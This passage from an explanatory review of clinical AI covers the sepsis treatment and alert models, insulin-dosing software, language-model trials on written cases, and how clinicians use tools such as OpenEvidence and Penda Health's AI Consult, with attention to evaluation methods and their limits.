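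The advice also depended on arbitrary choices. When the team grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the new recommendations agreed with the original ones only 26% of the time. A doctor asked to approve one of these recommendations could not tell that another run of the same software might have proposed something else.

As precautions, Komorowski and colleagues excluded rarely seen transitions, built 500 versions of the program and chose the one with the best cautious estimate of performance. They also assumed that doctors would follow the program's advice only 99% of the time, so that patients whose doctors departed from it still counted a little in the estimate. Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that giving no drugs seemed to beat the doctors in most runs, and that four-hour steps were too coarse for patients whose blood pressure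 can fall quickly.

The developers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that Jeter's group had used a different model and only 5,366 patients. They also argued that their program could not simply be favouring healthy, untreated patients, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. That argument answers one version of the objection, but not the problem of how few patients had received the treatment the program recommended. The developers reported that more than 5% of patients had received it in 513 of the 750 states, which means that at most 5% had in the other 237.

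The developers accepted that four hours was coarse and that their ranking of influential measurements could not explain the advice for an individual patient. They called the program "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

Later work on a different model suggests that good average results may not be enough, because a model may have no advantage in the patients for whom doctors are most likely to want advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) estimated from 6,928 patients' records that the model's recommendations were better than doctors' decisions overall, but that the advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and in those for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely.

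They then gave six such cases in writing to 228 American critical care physicians. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have given an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Doctors often adjusted a poor recommendation to a neighbouring dose that was better, rather than just accepting or rejecting it. But they were also drawn to the recommended treatment, about as strongly when it was poor as when it was good.

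These results still measure agreement with experts on paper. Sivaraman and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether sepsis treatment models would improve decisions in practice.

### Two systems that warn of sepsis

Other models were designed only to detect sepsis early, leaving treatment to the doctor. Epic supplied one with the record software that many American hospitals use. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives their main results as a sensitivity of 33%, a positive predictive value of 12%, and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

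By these figures, about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would flag 22 of those, miss the other 44, and raise about 159 false alarms.

A warning is also less useful when the doctor already suspects sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers limited it to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The article concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion. At one large hospital system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

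AUCs for this first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The number of alerts was high, and the positive predictive value was still low because few patients have sepsis.

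Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), whose results looked much better. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* explains that the version in use at one hospital sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, a change clinicians had asked for. Across five hospitals and 469,419 stays, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts and had a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

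This 38% is not directly comparable with Epic's 12%. Wong's team used a fixed definition to determine afterwards which patients had sepsis. The TREWS figure relies on the judgment of clinicians who had already seen the alert, which may have persuaded some of them that the patient had sepsis.

Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) then asked whether patients did better when clinicians responded quickly to an alert. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

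Prompt confirmation may have saved lives, since early antibiotics help in sepsis. But nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond early or late, and Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients with late responses may have had smaller or overwhelmed care teams. Suppose a well-staffed ward has more early responses and a lower death rate than an overwhelmed ward. Even if response time made no difference to the death rate within either ward, patients with early responses would die less often overall.

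| | Early confirmation | Later or no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed ward, 10% die | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Overstretched ward, 20% die | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Both wards together | 16 of 120 (13.3%) | 14 of 80 (17.5%) |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut mortality by about four percentage points, although it makes no difference in either ward. Differences between patients could mislead in a similar way. Doctors quickly recognise sepsis in someone with a high fever and an obvious infection. They may hesitate over our 74-year-old woman if she is confused but has no fever, and such patients may be more likely to die anyway. Adjustment can remove only recorded differences. The bias could also run the other way, because doctors may respond fastest to the patients closest to death.

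Even if confirming alerts promptly did save lives, this would show only the value of responding quickly to sepsis. Doctors would have noticed many of these infections without the alerts, so researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without TREWS to learn what the alerts add. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the TREWS study as a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is a stronger claim than the study's design supports.

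Studies with stronger designs remain scarce. A rapid review for AHRQ, a US government health research agency, covered work up to August 2023 and found 36 before-and-after studies without a separate comparison group. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened after hospitals introduced the alerts. One of these was a Thai trial that randomly assigned groups of patients. With alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without them. This improvement in the process of care is about the same size as the average effect of older reminders.

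### Insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Many use a pump, whose settings determine the background dose and the extra insulin for meals. A specialist normally reviews the glucose readings from time to time and adjusts these settings. Nimri and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could propose the adjustments as well as physicians could.

According to *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, the trial covered 108 pump users aged 10 to 21. Over six months, half received adjustments from the software and half from physicians. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports that 122 people were randomised. Both reviews report that the software was not inferior at keeping glucose within the target range, meaning that any disadvantage was smaller than a margin the researchers had fixed in advance. This does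 not show that the software was better. The software group had fewer severe adverse events, but such events are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether the software was safer.

Unlike the Watson studies, this trial compared patients' outcomes under each source of advice, so an adjustment could differ from the physician's and still prove just as good.

Later trials have had mixed results. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, software was again not inferior to senior physicians. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* tested weekly dose advice in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the advice and from 8.6% to 8.5% with an ordinary dose calculator. An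 earlier trial by Bisio and colleagues in 80 similar patients had found no significant improvement.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes another trial that found no benefit, in which an insulin calculator learned from each person's earlier doses. Users accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% for the ordinary calculator, and often took less insulin than it recommended. These users were patients deciding on their own doses, so the person who accepts or rejects a system's advice is not always a clinician. The trial cannot show whether overriding the advice made their results better or worse.

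Insulin dosing is well suited to software that proposes treatment. The software chooses only a few numbers, and a sensor continuously measures the result. If a change is slightly wrong, the readings show it within days and the next proposal can correct it. Gottesman and colleagues contrasted this with sepsis, where the only feedback is whether the patient survived, which comes after a long series of decisions. A trial of insulin software can therefore produce a result in a few months with about 100 people, whereas a trial of cancer treatments may need many more patients and several years.

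Quick feedback helps only if the measurement reflects what matters to the patient. Long trials in type 1 diabetes have linked better glucose control to fewer complications, such as eye and kidney damage. In sepsis, as Komorowski and colleagues pointed out in their reply, treatments that improved blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes reduced survival.

The antibiotic for the 74-year-old woman falls between insulin and sepsis treatment. Her fever should settle within days if the drug works, and an INR test after three to five days would show whether it is increasing the effect of her warfarin. But she takes only one course, so a program would have no earlier doses of hers to learn from. She could also have a serious bleed before the next test.

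## Language models on written cases, 2023 to 2026

The sepsis and insulin models worked on measurements such as blood pressure and glucose. Much of what doctors know about a patient is in prose, such as a referral letter or a note about an old rash. Large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text, can use this prose. They will answer questions about almost any disease, whereas MYCIN covered only a few kinds of infection. Researchers have still tested them much as the Stanford group tested MYCIN, by giving them written cases and asking specialists to mark the answers.

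### How a question becomes a plan

During training, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. To answer a question, it gives every possible next piece a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "nitrofurantoin 100 mg", for example, it might give "twice" 85% and "four" 10%. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different plans, and careful researchers run each case several times. The model can also give reasons for its plan, but it produces them in the same way as the plan. Unlike the rules that MYCIN displayed, these reasons may not be what determined the dose.

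A model working alone depends on its training, which stops at some date. Products for doctors therefore usually add a search of the medical literature, a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The doctor types a question, and the program turns it into a search of guidelines, journal articles or an edited reference work.
2. The search ranks short passages. It may look for the same words, or it may compare meanings by converting each passage into a long list of numbers, so that "UTI" and "bladder infection" get similar lists.
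3. The program gives the model the best few passages, together with the question and the company's standing instructions.
4. The model writes an answer from this material and marks which passage supports which statement. The program turns the marks into links.

With a language model, the doctor sees the plan first and may never open the source, whereas an infobutton only took the doctor to a source. Errors can occur at several points in the case of the 74-year-old woman with the urinary infection.

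| Where the error enters | What happens | What the answer proposes |
|---|---|---|
| A fact missing from the question | Her doctor does not mention the warfarin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, with no extra INR test |
| The wrong passage | The search finds guidance on bladder infections in women without a fever | Nitrofurantoin, which works poorly if the infection has reached a kidney |
| A misread source | A study found no significant increase in bleeding with nitrofurantoin, and the model writes that the drug is safe for her | Nitrofurantoin, although her kidneys work poorly |
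| A sound source misapplied | A drug reference advises half the dose for severely reduced kidney function, but hers is only moderately reduced | Half the dose she needs |

All four answers could carry real citations. Her doctor would discover the misread study by reading the cited passage, but this would not reveal the missing warfarin, because the guideline is sound and the model has quoted it correctly. A link shows that a document exists and perhaps that it contains the statement. The doctor still has to judge whether the document applies to this patient and whether better evidence contradicts it. A plan can also leave out the INR test even if every statement in it is well sourced.

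### Two trials with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual sources, such as UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. The cases came from the set of 105 that Berner and colleagues had used to test QMR and DXplain in 1994. They had never been released publicly, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data.

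For each case, the physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned a point, and correct findings, the final diagnosis and suitable next steps earned up to two points each. Most of the points were therefore for reasoning. Graders did not know which group an answer came from.

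Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly. That score comes from only three runs, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians with the usual sources runs from 2 to 30 percentage points.

Physicians who could consult GPT-4 did no better, although all 22 whose transcripts survived had used it. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians lacked practice in writing instructions for the model, whereas the researchers had refined theirs over several attempts. Physicians may also have clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The grid may also have contributed, because GPT-4 readily fills in every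 box, while a physician with about nine minutes per case may not write down everything that counts for and against a diagnosis.

Goh and many of the same colleagues ran a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), on management reasoning, which means deciding what to do for a patient, including tests, treatment and follow-up. They randomly divided 92 physicians into two groups of 46, again with and without GPT-4. The five cases unfolded in stages, and physicians could not change an answer after seeing what happened next.

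An expert panel agreed on the reasonable answers to each case and the points for each answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in the trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail, because the panel made the lists of answers as thorough as it could.

| | Diagnosis trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 92 |
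| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| Score with usual sources only | 74% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Adjusted benefit of access to GPT-4 (95% confidence interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Time per case, with and without GPT-4 | 519 and 565 seconds | 802 and 690 seconds |

The scores and times are medians in the diagnosis trial and means in the management trial. The difference in time was significant only in the management trial.

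The benefit in the management trial is real but hard to interpret. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, though adjusting for time alone still left a benefit of 5.4 points. Graders did not deduct points for bad recommendations, so a physician who recommended a suitable antibiotic and a dangerous painkiller for the 74-year-old woman would get the same credit as one who recommended only the antibiotic. The plans made with GPT-4 scored higher but were no safer in a separate analysis, where graders rated 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it as potentially causing severe harm.

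Doctors seem to have used the model's advice better in the management trial than in the diagnosis trial, but much of that difference comes from how well GPT-4 did alone. In diagnosis, it scored 18 points above physicians with the usual sources, so those who consulted it could miss a lot of good advice. In management, it scored only eight points above them, and the physicians who used it made up nearly all of the gap. The benefit of access may have been the same in both trials, since the confidence intervals overlap and the diagnosis trial was much smaller. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians interacted with the model could also explain the contrast.

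### o1-preview and the emergency department

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the cases from both trials to o1-preview, a newer model than GPT-4. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. On the five management cases, the median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians who had used GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with the usual sources. On the six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97%, which was not significantly higher than GPT-4's 92%.

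In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and unaided physicians on the management cases cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better. The scoring is one reason for doubt, because a model that lists every reasonable test and precaution gains points for all of them and loses none for the unnecessary ones. The physicians had also answered under time pressure for the earlier trial, and Brodeur and colleagues later had different graders score the model's answers. But GPT-4 benefited from the same scoring and still got less than half of o1-preview's score, so part of o1-preview's improvement over GPT-4 is probably real.

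For the study's most realistic test, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They gave the text to the full o1 model, GPT-4o and two experienced physicians, and asked each for a list of possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

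| Information available | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, after a brief assessment by staff | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

On arrival, when the least information was available, o1 had its largest lead and was right or nearly right for nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, the lead had fallen to two patients. The two graders gave the same score to just 54% of the lists. One of the paper's authors works at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

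These results concern diagnosis, even though the records came from real emergencies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The model gave second opinions on what was wrong with patients, and neither it nor the two physicians treated anyone. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors mostly decide whom to see first, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. They also point out that doctors use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. The physicians in the experiment had only the text, so they lacked information they would have had at the bedside.

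Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) claimed more in their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, than in the version later published in *Science*. The published title does not include "superhuman".

An earlier study tested emergency department decisions directly, and the models did worse. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo whether to admit patients, order scans or prescribe antibiotics, using notes from a random sample of 10,000 visits. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was on average 8% lower than a resident physician's, and GPT-3.5-turbo's was 24% lower. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that diagnoses well will also make good treatment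 decisions.

### Harm from what a plan omits

The scoring in the management trial did not penalize dangerous advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) set out to measure such advice directly in *First, do NOHARM*. They have since added models from 2026, but the paper is still a preprint. It uses 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients. These questions are closer to ordinary practice than the puzzles that medical journals publish, but they were still difficult enough for a doctor to ask for help.

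For each case, the team listed possible actions, 4,249 in all. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, and leaving it out counts as an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means a doctor should not take it, and recommending it counts as an error of commission. Ratings at the ends of the scale indicate the potential for severe harm, and the team counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

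A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. Suppose the experts want four things for the 74-year-old woman: a suitable antibiotic (24), a urine culture (8), an early INR test (8) and advice about when to come back (1). A model proposes all of these except the INR test, and adds a needless scan, which is a mild error. It has covered 33 of the 41 points it should have, so its recall is 80%. Of the 34 points' worth of actions it recommended, 33 were appropriate, so its precision is 97%. The main score, called F1, combines the two:

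F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 88%

If the model had included the INR test and left out the antibiotic, its recall would have been only 41%.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 prominent general and medical language models and four clinical products that search the literature. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained at least one potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Comparing models with doing nothing is useful where patients wait months for a specialist, but it sets a low standard elsewhere, because the usual alternative to a model's advice is the doctor's own plan.

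More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, but errors of commission also occurred. One case involved a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. A doctor reviewing the second plan would at least see the risky step, whereas a doctor reviewing a plan that omits an INR test has to remember the test unaided.

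*IatroBench* (2026) also scored the two kinds of error separately and found a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission, and a version of Claude Opus averaged 0.16 and 0.79, where higher scores mean more harm. A test that scored only dangerous recommendations would have classed both models among the safest.

Some of the omissions counted in NOHARM matter less than the totals make them seem. A language model marked the answers, after Wu and colleagues had checked that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. It often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real patients. The percentages show how much could go wrong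 if a doctor treated the answer as complete.

The experts also ignored cost, rating only medical harm to the patient. A plan that orders extra tests of doubtful value may therefore lose few points, even if each test means a bill and another trip for the patient. Wu and colleagues note that the experts placed many wasteful actions in the uncertain middle of the scale, so these actions counted as neither right nor harmful.

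### What 101 physicians did with GPT-5.4

The same preprint reports a randomised experiment with 101 fully trained generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two they could use reference works and the internet but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Wu and colleagues varied the order so practice would not favour one condition.

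Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Many physicians made little use of the AI. In cases where they consulted it, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages, and those who sent more did not score better. Their plans often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested.

Physicians who chose to use AI did much better than those who did not. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the randomised conditions, because physicians who used AI may have been more diligent, or may have used it for cases where it was most likely to help.

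Wu and colleagues also calculated that physicians would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4, if they had added every suggestion the model made to their plans. This is partly an effect of the scoring, since two lists combined nearly always cover more of the recommended actions than either alone, and the score rises as long as the additions are mostly sound. But it also shows that physicians had thought of things the model had missed. We can't tell from the combined score how often physicians left out a suggestion because they judged it unsuitable and how often they overlooked it.

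Unlike the physicians in the first GPT-4 trial, these physicians improved with a model's help. Even with this help, though, they did much worse than the model alone in both experiments. This suggests that much of the value of a good proposal can be lost when doctors make the final decision. Measuring how often doctors reject bad proposals requires separate experiments with deliberately wrong advice.

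Wu and colleagues also tried having a second model review the first one's plan. This helped only if the reviewing model was strong. Models reviewing the work of another company's model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than models reviewing their own, presumably because models from different companies made different mistakes. A reviewing model could suggest the missing INR test to the doctor, but it would also give the doctor more to read.

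A Stanford research grant partly funded the work, and some of the researchers had support from the National Institutes of Health and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. Several consult for technology companies, including Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes one of the model families they tested.

### General models and clinical products

A hospital can choose between a general model, such as GPT-5.5, and a product built for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence. In NOHARM, the four clinical products did better as a group than the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best model with openly available weights. Every system did worse when the team added case details that should not have changed the advice, such as an irrelevant earlier illness, but the clinical products' performance fell less.

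The search and the companies' standing instructions may each explain part of this advantage. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete plans, covering follow-up and counselling as well as treatment, the general models improved and the clinical products got slightly worse, probably because the clinical products' makers had already written such instructions. The clinical products still led. The team did not test the products' citations, so these results do not show whether doctors could rely on the links.

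The products in the main test also differed somewhat from what doctors use. Wu and colleagues asked several companies for a direct connection to their software and could run the full test only where they got one. They also typed some of the cases into clinical products by hand, and wherever they could compare the two methods, the scores from typing were lower. The tests were run at slightly different times, so the companies may have changed the software in between.

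By contrast, Vishwanath and colleagues found that general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study that Wu and colleagues cite.

A larger, blinded comparison again favoured the specialised product. It used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had typed into OpenEvidence. 149 practising American physicians compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, judging only questions from their own specialty. They preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Its wins exceeded its losses by 25 to 39 percentage points. A 30-point lead could mean, for example, that it won 55% of the comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest.

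Real questions make this test more relevant to practice than an examination, but these questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who had presumably learned what the product answers well. Its developers could also have tuned it on similar questions. The result held on 187 questions from HealthBench, a public test created by OpenAI, and among judges who did not use OpenEvidence. However, a preference is weaker evidence than a check against an agreed answer, because physicians may prefer a clear, well-referenced answer without noticing that it leaves something out.

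These studies used different questions, judges and model versions, so their disagreement is not surprising. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a ranking may be out of date within a year. A hospital would learn more by using its own doctors' questions to test the versions it can buy.

### When several plans are defensible

For all of these tests, someone has to decide what counts as a good answer. This is usually possible in diagnosis, because a biopsy or the course of the illness eventually reveals the disease. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* notes that researchers have studied how to evaluate management reasoning far less. A care plan has to account for the patient's preferences and what the health system can provide, and change as the disease does.

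Goh and colleagues give the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of a lung, with a high chance of being cancer. The best next step can differ between patients even when the medical facts about the nodule are the same. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to return, and a scheduled one for a patient whose clinic reliably arranges follow-up. A patient who dreads invasive procedures might have a different kind of scan first, and one with little time left to live might just have the nodule checked at intervals.

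The 74-year-old woman's doctor has similar choices. The patient could go into hospital for antibiotics through a drip, or take tablets at home and get a phone call the next day. If the culture shows that only trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole will work, she could take it with frequent INR tests, as long as she can get to a laboratory. She may accept some extra risk to stay at home, especially if her last hospital stay left her confused and weak. Another patient with the same results might feel safer on a ward.

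The panels in the management trial gave credit for every reasonable answer. This is fair to physicians who practise differently, but it cannot show whether someone chose the right plan for a particular patient. Accepting only one plan would penalise a doctor who chose a different one to respect the patient's wishes. When a model and a doctor disagree about a case with several reasonable plans, a third expert's opinion may only add another preference.

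A model can take the woman's preferences into account if somebody types them in, and it can also ask about them. In a written case, though, the author has already found the relevant facts, left out most of the irrelevant ones and put what remained in order. Goh and colleagues caution that their diagnostic cases did not test how well anyone interviews a patient or collects information. If the woman does not think to mention a painkiller she buys without a prescription, neither a model nor a doctor can take it into account until somebody asks.

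Written cases also end once the question is answered. The physicians in these studies had no other patients waiting and no responsibility for what happened next, so they may have read the advice more carefully than they would at work, or less carefully. Nobody had to arrange a laboratory appointment for the woman in three days' time, and the studies could not measure whether the antibiotic worked or whether she bled, which would require trials with patients.

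## Language models in daily practice, 2024 to 2026

Clinicians began using language models at work before anyone had run such trials. The fullest record of what they ask comes from OpenEvidence, a clinical product. In *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform* (*JAMA*, 15 October 2026), Patel and colleagues analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 American clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, submitted between January 2024 and June 2026.

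OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users to 703,265 over that period, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* About 70% of users returned the following month in early 2024, and about 90% did in 2026. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, contrasts this with electronic health records, which American doctors adopted slowly and mostly after government regulation. Hospitals have sometimes adopted the tool after their staff did. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, formally integrated OpenEvidence when its clinicians were already using it on their own, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026).

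Individual use is lower than the totals suggest. Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that physicians averaged 37.1 queries in a month of use, or fewer than two per working day, and that nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5. Ely's team observed family doctors in Iowa in the 1990s and found that they raised about three questions for every ten patients. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have about six questions. An average user probably still takes most questions elsewhere or leaves them unanswered.

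### Questions about treatment

Patel and colleagues used a large language model to classify 38.8 million of the queries by purpose and topic. Of the physicians' queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, including 33.1% on treatment and management and 13.9% on diagnosis. These percentages are shares of queries, although TechTarget reports the first as a share of physicians. One physician may send dozens of queries of different kinds, so the figures don't show how many physicians ask for advice on treatment.

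Physicians asked about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis. But Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, points out that most published evaluations of such tools cover diagnosis and examination questions, so the tools' reliability for choosing a drug or dose is largely unknown.

Only some questions about treatment ask the model to propose one. The doctor of the 74-year-old woman with the urinary infection might ask how reduced kidney function affects the dose of cefuroxime. In that case, the doctor has already chosen the drug and gets a fact that she could have found in a drug reference. Or she might describe the fever, the reduced kidney function, the warfarin and the rash, and ask what to prescribe. The published categories do not separate these two kinds of question, so the share of answers that amount to proposals could be well below a third.

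Other results suggest that looking things up remains common. Physicians mostly searched for evidence, such as studies and guidelines, when asking about their own specialty, and for information about diseases and drugs when asking about other specialties. But habits may change with experience. Ben Long, a doctor in Mississippi, told The New York Times that he first used OpenEvidence for factual questions but now regards it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

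The share of queries outside the physician's own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians. Jeannot sees a risk of automation bias, because doctors are least able to check answers in unfamiliar fields. This concern is fair for the 70% of surgeons' queries that were unrelated to surgery, but less convincing for emergency physicians. For example, a question about heart failure probably counts as cardiology, although emergency physicians treat the condition every week.

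Physicians within ten years of leaving medical school sent 61.8% of physicians' queries to the service, and those with 20 or more years of experience sent 16.5%. In an editorial published with the study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross ask whether ready-made summaries help early-career doctors learn or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning. They also warn that citing a reference does not make an answer valid.

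The study describes use and did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients benefited. Tests of accuracy have produced conflicting results. Two of the usage study's authors, Patel and Jena, also worked on the test most favourable to OpenEvidence, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three of the usage study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the research. Jeannot adds that *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to OpenEvidence. These ties matter less for a count of queries than they would for a test of accuracy.

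OpenEvidence also depends on advertising, from which it expects $400 million to $500 million this year, according to Avvenire. Its revenue comes from advertisers who want to reach doctors while they decide what to prescribe, whereas the editors of a subscription reference work are accountable to its readers. Nobody has shown that the advertising affects OpenEvidence's answers.

OpenEvidence is moving closer to the point where clinicians make decisions. Mount Sinai, another New York hospital system, announced in March 2026 that doctors, nurses and pharmacists would be able to open it inside the patient record, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). By September, OpenEvidence was receiving more than 42 million queries a month. It still responds only when a clinician asks, so it does not check plans that nobody thought to question.

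### A model that reads the clinician's draft

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model in a different way. Its tool, AI Consult, reads what the clinician has written and comments without being asked. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and often work without a senior colleague to consult. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues explain how the tool works:

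1. The officer fills in part of the record, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs.
2. When the officer leaves that field, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, together with summaries of clinical guidelines and examples of good responses.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
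4. Green means that it found no concern. Yellow is a bell that the officer may click or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.
5. The officer can then change the entry, which triggers another check, or leave it as it was.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman came to one of these clinics and the officer entered trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. If the notes mentioned warfarin, the model could return a red warning even though nobody had written a rule about that combination. If the notes left out the warfarin, a green tick might make the prescription look safer than it was.

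The developers went through several versions before finding a moment when the advice was useful. The first, in 2024, required clinicians to click a button for a response, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. For the second, the developers tried running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Red warnings about incomplete medical histories had also appeared so often that they risked causing alert fatigue, so the developers relaxed the criteria for them.

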